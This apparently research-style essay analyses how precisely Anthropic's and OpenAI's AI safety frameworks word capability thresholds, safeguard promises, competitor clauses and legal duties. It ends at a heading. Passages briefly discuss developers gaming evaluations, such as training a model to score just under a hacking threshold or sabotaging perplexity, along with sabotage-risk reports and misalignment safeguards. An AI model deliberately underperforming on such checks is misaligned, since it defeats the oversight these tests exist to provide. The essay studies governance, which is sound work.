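Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber offence, which the company covers in its separate compliance framework. The policy's table of capability thresholds has four rows, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A recruit or customer who reads only the voluntary policy would not learn what level of hacking ability leads the company to add safeguards.

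Outsiders can learn even less from a missing threshold than from a vague one. If Anthropic's policy set a threshold at "meaningful" help with cyberattacks, readers could at least say that it clearly covered some models.

Developers can also remove a threshold. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes as the ability to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, partly because it thought many of the risks needed a society-wide response. thezvi found this unconvincing, since OpenAI would still have to do its own part. The 2026 legal document covers the subject again as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and sets no tiers for it, though it sets them for the other three categories.

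### Exact details around an open phrase

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is detailed but still vague. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for expertise whose scarcity currently makes such weapons hard to develop. In footnotes, Anthropic specifies that the experts with this knowledge number in the hundreds, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

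These details rule out several misunderstandings. For example, a model that helps an amateur make a known poison clearly doesn't qualify. But suppose a model can do everything a world-leading specialist would do except solve one problem in ten, and a team could get past most of those problems by trial and error. Whether the model substitutes for the specialist is still a matter of judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous in version 3.0 of its policy, which referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, the company specified that it meant the first (Anthropic, 2026).

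The difference could decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If researchers became twice as productive but still had to wait for the same scarce computing power, capabilities might improve only 30% faster. The policy now includes a worked example in which a normal year brings a ninefold increase in "effective scaleup" (computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined), so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

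An added definition removed the ambiguity, but the threshold is still vague because it must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. If AI accounts for a third of the acceleration and new computers for the rest, the worked example doesn't help decide whether the doubling qualifies.

### Benchmark thresholds

A threshold can avoid this kind of dispute by naming a test and a score. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on such quantitative benchmarks. A hypothetical cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 40 of 100 named hacking tasks.

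The result still depends on how the developer runs the test. Giving the model better tools or more attempts can raise its score. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The score also depends on which tasks happen to be selected. If a model can solve 40% of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random selection of 100 will be more than five points too high or too low about a quarter of the time. A developer that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could run the test several times and report the lowest score. To prevent this, the framework would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for combining results.

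A precise score may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations, has this weakness. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one was much better at planning an attack.

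OpenAI already uses numerical thresholds internally. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework describes these tests without giving the figures. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High. If the model scores above them, the group can still ask for further research before deciding. OpenAI therefore uses the numbers to decide when to look more closely at a model, but the group still judges the model against the framework's vague descriptions of High and Critical.

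### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached the threshold. Help Net Security reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical but was already applying stricter security.

The phrase "cannot rule out" sets the burden of proof. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold. It won't add safeguards if its rule requires the chance to be above 50%, but it will if its rule is to add them unless the chance is below 5%. The second rule makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and a 5% cutoff implies that it is 19 times as bad.

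The rule can make a vague threshold safer, though no less vague. Nobody can confidently place a borderline model below the threshold, so a developer that followed the rule strictly would protect all such models. But "rule out" is also vague. One team might accept a 5% chance of being wrong while another insists on 1%, and neither OpenAI framework gives a figure.

OpenAI also doesn't promise to use the rule. In the legal document, it says it has allowed for uncertainty in the past by, for example, treating models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it couldn't rule this out. A customer can take this as evidence of OpenAI's habits, but OpenAI could drop the practice without breaking any commitment.

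In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The disputed judgement mattered somewhat less because the report was due whether or not Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

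### From "will" to "may"

Safeguard clauses vary in how much they commit a developer to. A simple way to compare them is to ask what the developer would have to do to break each one.

| Wording | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Will", with a number | Anthropic will publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months | Seven months without a report |
| "Won't", with a vague standard | OpenAI won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Deploying a model whose safeguards OpenAI considered insufficient |
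| "Expect to" | Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for known biological weapons | Not having expected this when it wrote the policy |
| "As appropriate" | OpenAI tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate" | Choosing safeguards that OpenAI considered inappropriate |
| "May" | OpenAI may seek advice from outside experts | Nothing |

Outsiders can check the first promise against a calendar. Whether the company has broken any of the next three depends on what people inside it believed, which outsiders usually can't see.

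Developers sometimes break exact promises, and these breaches are easy to recognise. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. If the policy had only promised to run tests "regularly", nobody could have identified the delay as a breach. Anthropic said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to show a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

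Most of the exact promises are about procedure. OpenAI promises to review its legal framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes within 30 days. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. These promises make it easier to see what a company is doing, but a company could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

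"Sufficiently minimize" is the most important phrase in OpenAI's framework, because it determines when a High model can go on sale. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the ways it could cause harm, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk from other companies' models, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can reject. The framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain. If a model's safeguards reduced the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the group could call that sufficient or insufficient without contradicting the text.

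The strongest response in OpenAI's framework is for Critical models, where OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The word "halt" is clear, but under this clause the halt could end once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards should be. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, which is again a vague standard.

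Some of Anthropic's clauses are firmer. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep its models' filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. This promise is coarse, since Anthropic doesn't say how much better the filters will be, but it sets a minimum that testers could check with access to both the old and new filters. But for the most advanced automated research, Anthropic says it can't unilaterally guarantee how safe its models will be. It also calls the targets in its safety roadmap public goals that are "not hard commitments".

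Another clause commits Anthropic either to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. The policy therefore allows the company to weaken a safeguard, but not to conceal a noteworthy change. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

Companies can describe safeguards exactly. In August 2026, separately from its framework, OpenAI announced new monitoring for its most capable training runs. Constantin reports that the monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and needs about 20% extra computing power. A customer can learn more from those two figures about what the company was then prepared to spend on monitoring than from a promise of "robust" safeguards. But OpenAI hadn't promised in its framework to continue this monitoring.

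### What "may" can tell a reader

The section on outside experts in OpenAI's legal document has three sentences, and each contains "may". OpenAI may ask experts for input, this may include independent tests, and the company may also rely on published research. OpenAI would comply with the section whether it consulted twenty experts about its next model or none.

Readers can't learn what OpenAI will do from the literal meaning of such a clause, but they can still learn something by considering what else the company could have written. OpenAI uses "will" for the yearly review elsewhere in the document, so it could have used the word here too. A reader might infer that OpenAI would have promised to consult experts if it had been sure of doing so.

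How much a reader should infer from "will" or "may" depends on how often different developers use each word. Suppose half of all developers are reliable, meaning that they always consult outside experts. Reliable developers write "will" 60% of the time and "may" 40% of the time. The others write "will" 10% of the time and "may" 90% of the time. A reader who sees "will" should raise the probability that the developer is reliable from 50% to 86%, and one who sees "may" should lower it to 31%.

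Now suppose lawyers advise everyone to avoid promises, so that reliable developers write "may" 85% of the time. A reader who sees "may" should still give the developer a 49% chance of being reliable. The word is now almost useless as evidence, although its literal meaning hasn't changed.

A change in the same developer's wording can be more revealing. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group "is responsible for assessing" whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The review may have become optional, or OpenAI may have been describing a wider set of decisions, since the post also discusses early research while the framework mainly concerns deployment.

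"May" restricts a developer when it gives permission to someone else. For example, OpenAI says that employees may request and receive a summary of a model's test results, subject to limits for sensitive information. Managers would break this clause if they refused every request. "May" and "could" also restrict a developer when followed by "only if", as in OpenAI's clause about competitors.

### Clauses about competitors

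OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that such a release would increase the danger whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could easily tell whether OpenAI had made an announcement, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the risk had "meaningfully" increased.

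The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose three developers with dangerous models all adopt this clause, and their protections score 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. The developer with a score of 2 can't use the clause, because both competitors are already more protective. The other two could lower their protections to just above 2 if they judged the added risk small.

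Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't specify how much weight this should have. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a competitor's model already poses a similar danger. It isn't clear that OpenAI would then have to make the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

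Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

It makes a stronger commitment for when it is ahead. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

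When nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's clause favours keeping safeguards, while Anthropic's favours freedom to continue. OpenAI's ordinary commitments remain in force until it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay doesn't apply until it has clear evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that wording still allows it to decide against a pause.

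If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic considers the overall risk from the industry high, it must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. These procedural requirements make it easier to see how competitors' behaviour influences Anthropic, but they don't limit that influence.

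### Two systematic readings

Picking out individual phrases can make a framework look better or worse than it is. Two studies from 2025 used more systematic methods.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, analysed OpenAI's April 2025 framework using affordance theory, which examines what an object makes easier or harder for people to do. They assessed whether the framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows particular actions, and checked its coverage against the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. They found that the framework requests that OpenAI evaluate a small minority of these risks and demands no safety practices.

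The finding about demands is less damning than it sounds, because much of it follows from the definition. In affordance theory, an object requests an action if people can ignore the request and carry on, and demands the action if they can't carry on without complying. For example, an online form demands an email address if no one can continue without entering one. A framework document can't stop a company from releasing a model, so under a strict version of the definition, even the sentence "we will never release this model" would only be a request.

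The categories are more useful if they cover the people and institutions behind the document. A framework could then count as demanding a safeguard if an independent board had to approve each release and would refuse any release without it. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee, so the study's criticism of who can override the Safety Advisory Group is fair. But the same criticism would apply if every threshold were a precise score, so the study is better evidence about enforcement than about vague language.

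OpenAI deliberately restricts the framework to severe harms that are plausible, measurable and new, and that happen at once or can't be undone, so we would expect the study's comparison with the risk catalogue to show that it covers a low share of all known AI risks. The study is also limited to one version of one company's framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

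The second failing seems to conflict with METR's finding that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development. This is probably because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how well it was specified. METR would count OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models, even though nobody can say exactly when a model becomes Critical.

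The study also found that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, compared with 35% for the best actual framework. Some developers could therefore be more specific, since their competitors already are. The improvements needed to score above 52% may not all be possible. Numerical limits on risk, for example, are common in aviation and nuclear power, but those industries have decades of data on how their equipment fails.

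These scores rate what companies wrote, not whether they followed it, so a company could score high for a detailed framework that it ignores. The percentages also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so small differences between companies mean little. Some scores are already out of date because Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026.

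## Other reasons for imprecise wording and how to tell them apart

A developer that doesn't want to mislead anyone could still write that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It may not know how to measure the risk or what its next model will be like. It may worry that people would game an exact test, or its lawyers may have warned it against promises that a court could enforce. Each of these explanations is an alternative to bias, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern of wording.

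### Measuring a danger that nobody has observed

Developers test models to learn how likely a catastrophe is, but no test measures that directly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats Anthropic's first policy as a measurement model, which estimates something unobservable from observable evidence. The evidence includes test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The estimate can be wrong because the tests don't reflect the real danger, or because different testers get different results.

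Suppose five testers spend a week trying to get usable weapon instructions from a model and fail. A team with a better chemist might have succeeded in two days, so the model could still be dangerous. Kasirzadeh adds that several models could each fall below a threshold but exceed it together. An exact score for one model would not measure their combined capability.

A company can't easily write an exact threshold for capabilities it can't foresee. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgraded model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He says nobody could clearly have known beforehand when such abilities would appear. He expects further "transformative capabilities" soon, but doesn't know what they will be.

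If thresholds are vague because capabilities are hard to measure, cyber thresholds should be more exact than biological ones, since a developer can let a model attack a copy of a real network but can't let a novice make a pathogen. OpenAI's cyber thresholds aren't noticeably more exact, since "reasonably hardened" is about as vague as "meaningful" in the biological ones. Cyber capabilities are also hard to test, because a copied network lacks the staff who might notice an intruder, but measurement problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

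### Room to respond to the unexpected

An exact rule may fit future models badly. In 2023, Anthropic left the higher levels of its policy undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that might reach them. Defining them too early could have led its staff to spend months preparing for the wrong danger. Kasirzadeh sees a risk in waiting too, because a company could keep shifting an undefined level and postponing its safeguards.

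The need for flexibility explains less of the vague wording than it first seems to, because an exact threshold only sets a minimum, and a developer can always add safeguards that its framework doesn't require. Vague wording may help safety staff argue for those safeguards, but the company doesn't need it to add them. A developer needs vague wording only if it wants room to do less than an exact rule would require. Wanting that room can be reasonable, for instance when a harmless model scores highly on a badly designed test, but a developer with little resolve would want it too.

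Developers can also amend their frameworks, as Anthropic has done many times. An amendment is public and has a date, whereas a company can reinterpret a word like "meaningful" without telling anyone. A developer that wants flexibility only to respond well to new dangers should therefore usually be content to amend the text, while one that wants to hide a retreat would prefer to reinterpret it.

### Exact tests and gaming

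Under the hypothetical threshold of 40 out of 100 hacking tasks, a developer whose model solves 43 could train it to do slightly worse on those tasks and release it with a score of 39. If an outside assessor instead sets the threshold after the test, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50, a model that scores 39 has a 45% chance of needing the safeguards, so scoring just below 40 no longer guarantees that the developer avoids them.

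This works because the developer doesn't know where the assessor will set the threshold. A developer that interprets its own vague threshold doesn't face that uncertainty, since it can decide that 43 isn't "meaningful". Gaming therefore explains vague wording only if someone other than the people who might cheat interprets it. Even then, a safety team that wants to stop a research team in the same company from training to the test doesn't need vague wording, because it could keep an exact number secret, much as OpenAI keeps its "indicative thresholds" unpublished.

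Developers can also manipulate exact figures if they choose the figures themselves. Kasirzadeh points out that a company could argue for defining a catastrophe by a higher death toll so that its system falls into a lower risk class.

### What the laws require

The legal explanation begins with California's SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the digest reproduced by Plural Policy, the bill requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework describing how they "approach" matters such as national standards.

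The law also forbids a large developer from making "materially false or misleading statements" about its framework (DLA Piper, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the ban covers statements about whether the company has implemented and complied with its framework. Developers must also report the steps they have taken under the framework. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and does six has to admit the shortfall or risk making a false statement. Had it promised "appropriate" testing instead, it could report after six weeks that it kept its promise, and a prosecutor would find that hard to disprove.

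The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Legislators added this exemption by amendment and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As DLA Piper describes it, the exemption covers statements, so it may not excuse a company that honestly promises eight weeks and later decides to stop after six. Lawyers therefore have more reason to loosen a promise about future conduct than a description of a model. A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT‑5.3‑Codex.

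New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks and to describe "in detail" how they handle listed matters, including capability thresholds (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The demand for detail could discourage vague wording. But the law refers to the thresholds the developer uses, so each developer still chooses its own.

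New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment in March 2026 cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also limited the extra duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. A first fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

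The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for a safety framework with measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. European law therefore pushes developers towards exact wording but also makes it more expensive to break an exact promise.

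### How a penalty for misstatement changes the model

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. We can apply it to the earlier example, in which a developer would wait between 0 and 12 months and wants readers to expect 1.2 months more than the truth. Suppose that each developer must now state a number of months, m, and that its loss is

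(a − s − b)² + k(m − s)².

The first part is the loss from the readers' response, as before. The second is the penalty for misstatement, weighted by k. If k is 1, misstating the delay by two months hurts the developer as much as it does when readers plan for a delay two months longer or shorter than the developer wants.

Most developers then claim they would wait about 1.2 months longer than they actually would. A developer that exaggerated slightly more would gain b at the margin from the readers' response and lose k(m − s) from the penalty, where m − s is the exaggeration. These are equal when m − s = b/k, so doubling the penalty's weight, k, halves the exaggeration. Developers with almost no patience exaggerate less.

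Readers who know this can subtract the exaggeration and work out how long each developer would wait, unless the developer would wait more than about 10.3 months. Those developers all claim 12, the highest number on the scale. Kartik proves that some senders at the top always give the same message, however heavy the penalty. But readers still learn far more than they do from the two messages that were possible without a penalty.

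In this model, a law against false statements should make frameworks more informative, but the model assumes that every message is a number, which can be false. A developer can instead promise "adequate" safeguards, and a court may be unable to say whether the safeguards are adequate.

If exact promises carried no risk for an honest developer, readers would still learn a lot, because the most resolute developers would give their numbers first and the others would follow. The same thing happened in the example of the ward manager who could show the rota.

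Even an honest number can be risky, because a company may break a promise through a mistake or an emergency. Suppose developers want to look as patient as possible, and the penalties for false numbers are so heavy that nobody states one. Suppose also that stating any number creates a legal risk that developers dislike as much as looking two months less patient. A developer that would wait 6 months then gets the equivalent of 4 by saying so, and one that would wait 4 months gets the equivalent of 2. If everyone below 4 months is vague, readers expect a vague developer to wait 2 months on average, so a developer that would wait 4 months does equally well either way. Developers that would wait longer give numbers, and those that would wait less stay vague.

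If the legal risk were as bad as losing five months of reputation, the five-sixths of developers that would wait less than 10 months would all be vague. The rest would give honest numbers. Enforcement can thus make frameworks vaguer overall even though it makes exact statements more believable.

The least resolute developers are the first to become vague in this example, so a company blaming its lawyers for vague wording is still reason for suspicion. This example applies only if the legal risk is large. A $1 million fine would matter little to the companies SB 53 covers, but an investigation, a shareholder lawsuit or a European fine could cost them far more.

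### Predictions side by side

| Explanation | Who is least precise | Where wording is least precise | As tests improve | Once laws apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Developers that most want to seem more resolute than they are | The strongest promises | No change | Exact claims become more informative |
| Poor measurement | Developers with the weakest tests | Capabilities that are hard to test | Wording sharpens | No change |
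| Unforeseen cases | Developers whose models change fastest | Capability levels far beyond current models | Wording sharpens as models approach them | No change |
| Gaming | Developers that set tests for others to pass | Thresholds that require the costliest safeguards | No change | Depends on who runs the tests |
| Legal caution | Developers with the most to lose in court | Promises that a court can enforce | No change | Promises loosen |

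Bias and ignorance of future models are hard to tell apart because the most demanding promises usually concern the most advanced models. Both explanations therefore predict that a framework will be vaguest about its highest capability level.

A better test is whether a framework is also vague about matters wholly under the developer's control. A company may not know what its models will be able to do in two years, but it can decide now who has the power to stop a release and whether an internal review is compulsory. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, and better tests or forecasts wouldn't help a company fill that gap. Similarly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group.

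Developers are precise about some things they control. In the same post, OpenAI says that it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access, a clear and probably inconvenient rule. Frameworks also contain exact dates for reports and reviews. If developers tend to be precise about duties they can easily meet and vague about those that could delay a profitable model, bias and legal caution explain this better than poor measurement does. Wording about the power to veto a release is a more reliable test than wording about the length of a delay, because how long a company would wait may depend on its competitors.

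Comparing two documents from the same company can test whether legal caution explains imprecise wording. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework and a compliance document, and each company has the same tests and much the same knowledge of the future available when writing both. Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its voluntary policy fits the legal explanation. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Its compliance document covers smaller disasters than its voluntary framework does and repeats the Critical cyber threshold almost exactly, but it uses "may" throughout its section on outside experts. The two kinds of document also have different readers, so bias could account for some of the differences.

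### What changed between versions

Anthropic's thresholds have become more precise. Kasirzadeh notes that version 1.0 left the details of its fourth safety level and all higher levels undecided. The 2026 policy describes its threshold for novel weapons in some detail, and an April revision removed the ambiguity about doubling the pace of AI progress. We would expect these changes if the company had been waiting to learn more about its models.

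Its promise to pause, by contrast, became vaguer. In February 2026, the company replaced the general promise in its first policy with one that applies only in certain circumstances. The change came within two months of SB 53 taking effect, so lawyers may have asked for it. But competition had also intensified, and the company's models were getting closer to the point at which it might have to keep the promise. The new promise is also weaker, which could have an honest explanation outside the five given here: a company that no longer intends to pause alone has reason to promise less.

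OpenAI loosened an important clause five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Its 2023 framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Assigning a "medium" score took judgement too, but the old rule at least referred to a described level. The law itself can't have caused the change, though OpenAI's lawyers could have seen regulation coming, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024 that the governor vetoed.

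The same revision did little to sharpen OpenAI's biological threshold. It changed "meaningfully improved assistance" to "meaningful counterfactual assistance", even though the company had sixteen months to improve its tests. This counts somewhat against the measurement explanation.

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, and the new version will be a better test because the company now has much more evidence from Astra about what a model near the Critical cyber threshold can do. If the wording was imprecise because capabilities were hard to measure, the new cyber thresholds should be more exact. If legal caution matters more, the new safeguard clauses should be looser than the old ones.

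Even a clear result would prove little. If two companies' wording were each equally likely to become tighter or looser, both would move in the predicted direction a quarter of the time by chance. Only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, some have never substantially revised them, and they copy one another. Nobody has an independent measure of the developers' bias or resolve. Researchers could compare how wording changed among companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, but the larger companies also tend to have more advanced models and more lawyers.

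### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In an essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom reports that under this second proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew, but the post did not specify how to enforce them.

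Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI reports its logarithm, where lower means better predictions. GPT‑3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT‑4 about 0.91, while the model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range is on average about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

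A developer has good reason to want exact limits when its rivals must obey them too, because it then relies on their promises as well as making its own. Suppose it values the safety benefit of a six-month pause at 5. Pausing alone would cost it 8 in lost business, so it would refuse. Pausing together with its rivals would cost it only 2, so it would accept. But a shared promise to pause at "dangerous" capabilities wouldn't reassure it, because each rival could interpret that word to suit itself. OpenAI similarly argues that common standards would spare cautious developers a competitive disadvantage.

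Anthropic has also proposed stricter rules for the whole industry than it has adopted alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's voluntary rule bars each new model for 14 days from research on the next model's capabilities. The two rules may not cover exactly the same work, but the proposed legal delay is four to six times as long.

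OpenAI's proposal is less exact than it looks. Pachocki proposed a unit of measurement, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date. He suggests that developers might first need a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but he doesn't say how good it would have to be.

The choice of unit also affects which developer would have to stop first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 104, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160. They score 0.80 and 0.65 per token, so a rule that stops models below 0.70 would stop only the second. OpenAI employees replied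 that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't difficult. The problem may well be innocent, but a biased developer could favour itself with an exact rule in the same way.

An exact limit might also miss most of what makes a model dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit slightly below GPT‑4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

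Rivals could game the limit too. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks a developer could easily worsen its perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most alternatives would be easier to game, though he agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple. OpenAI was willing to propose a published metric that its competitors could exploit, which counts against fear of gaming as a major reason for its vague thresholds.

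The proposal is weaker evidence on whether measurement problems explain imprecise wording. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years and could have used this exact number in its own framework, but Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It therefore couldn't simply replace a threshold for biological or cyber capabilities. He also says that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Commercial secrecy may explain some missing numbers, though not a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

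OpenAI could make a more revealing offer by naming a limit and promising to stop there if its main competitors did the same. It would lose little if they refused. A company held back only by competition should find such a promise attractive, but Pachocki's essay didn't include one. He may have been waiting for a fair way to compare scores between laboratories, or OpenAI may not yet know where it would be willing to stop.

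## What developers did when their thresholds were reached

Outsiders can't tell from a framework's wording how much a developer would give up to follow it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to make decisions that their frameworks covered, so outsiders could compare the wording with what the companies did.

### GPT‑5.3‑Codex and the disputed safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its first launch of a model it treated as High in cyber capability. According to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

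OpenAI based the High label for GPT‑5.3‑Codex on three tests, each with its own pass mark. In one, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and its predecessor completed 8. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would complete it about 81% of the time. Irregular, an outside security company, tried GPT‑5.3‑Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none. OpenAI regarded strong results on all three of its own tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It applied the label anyway, as a precaution.

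When OpenAI uses a model at this level internally on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's wishes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it had meant something narrower. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI believed GPT‑5.3‑Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

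### Which reading fits the text better

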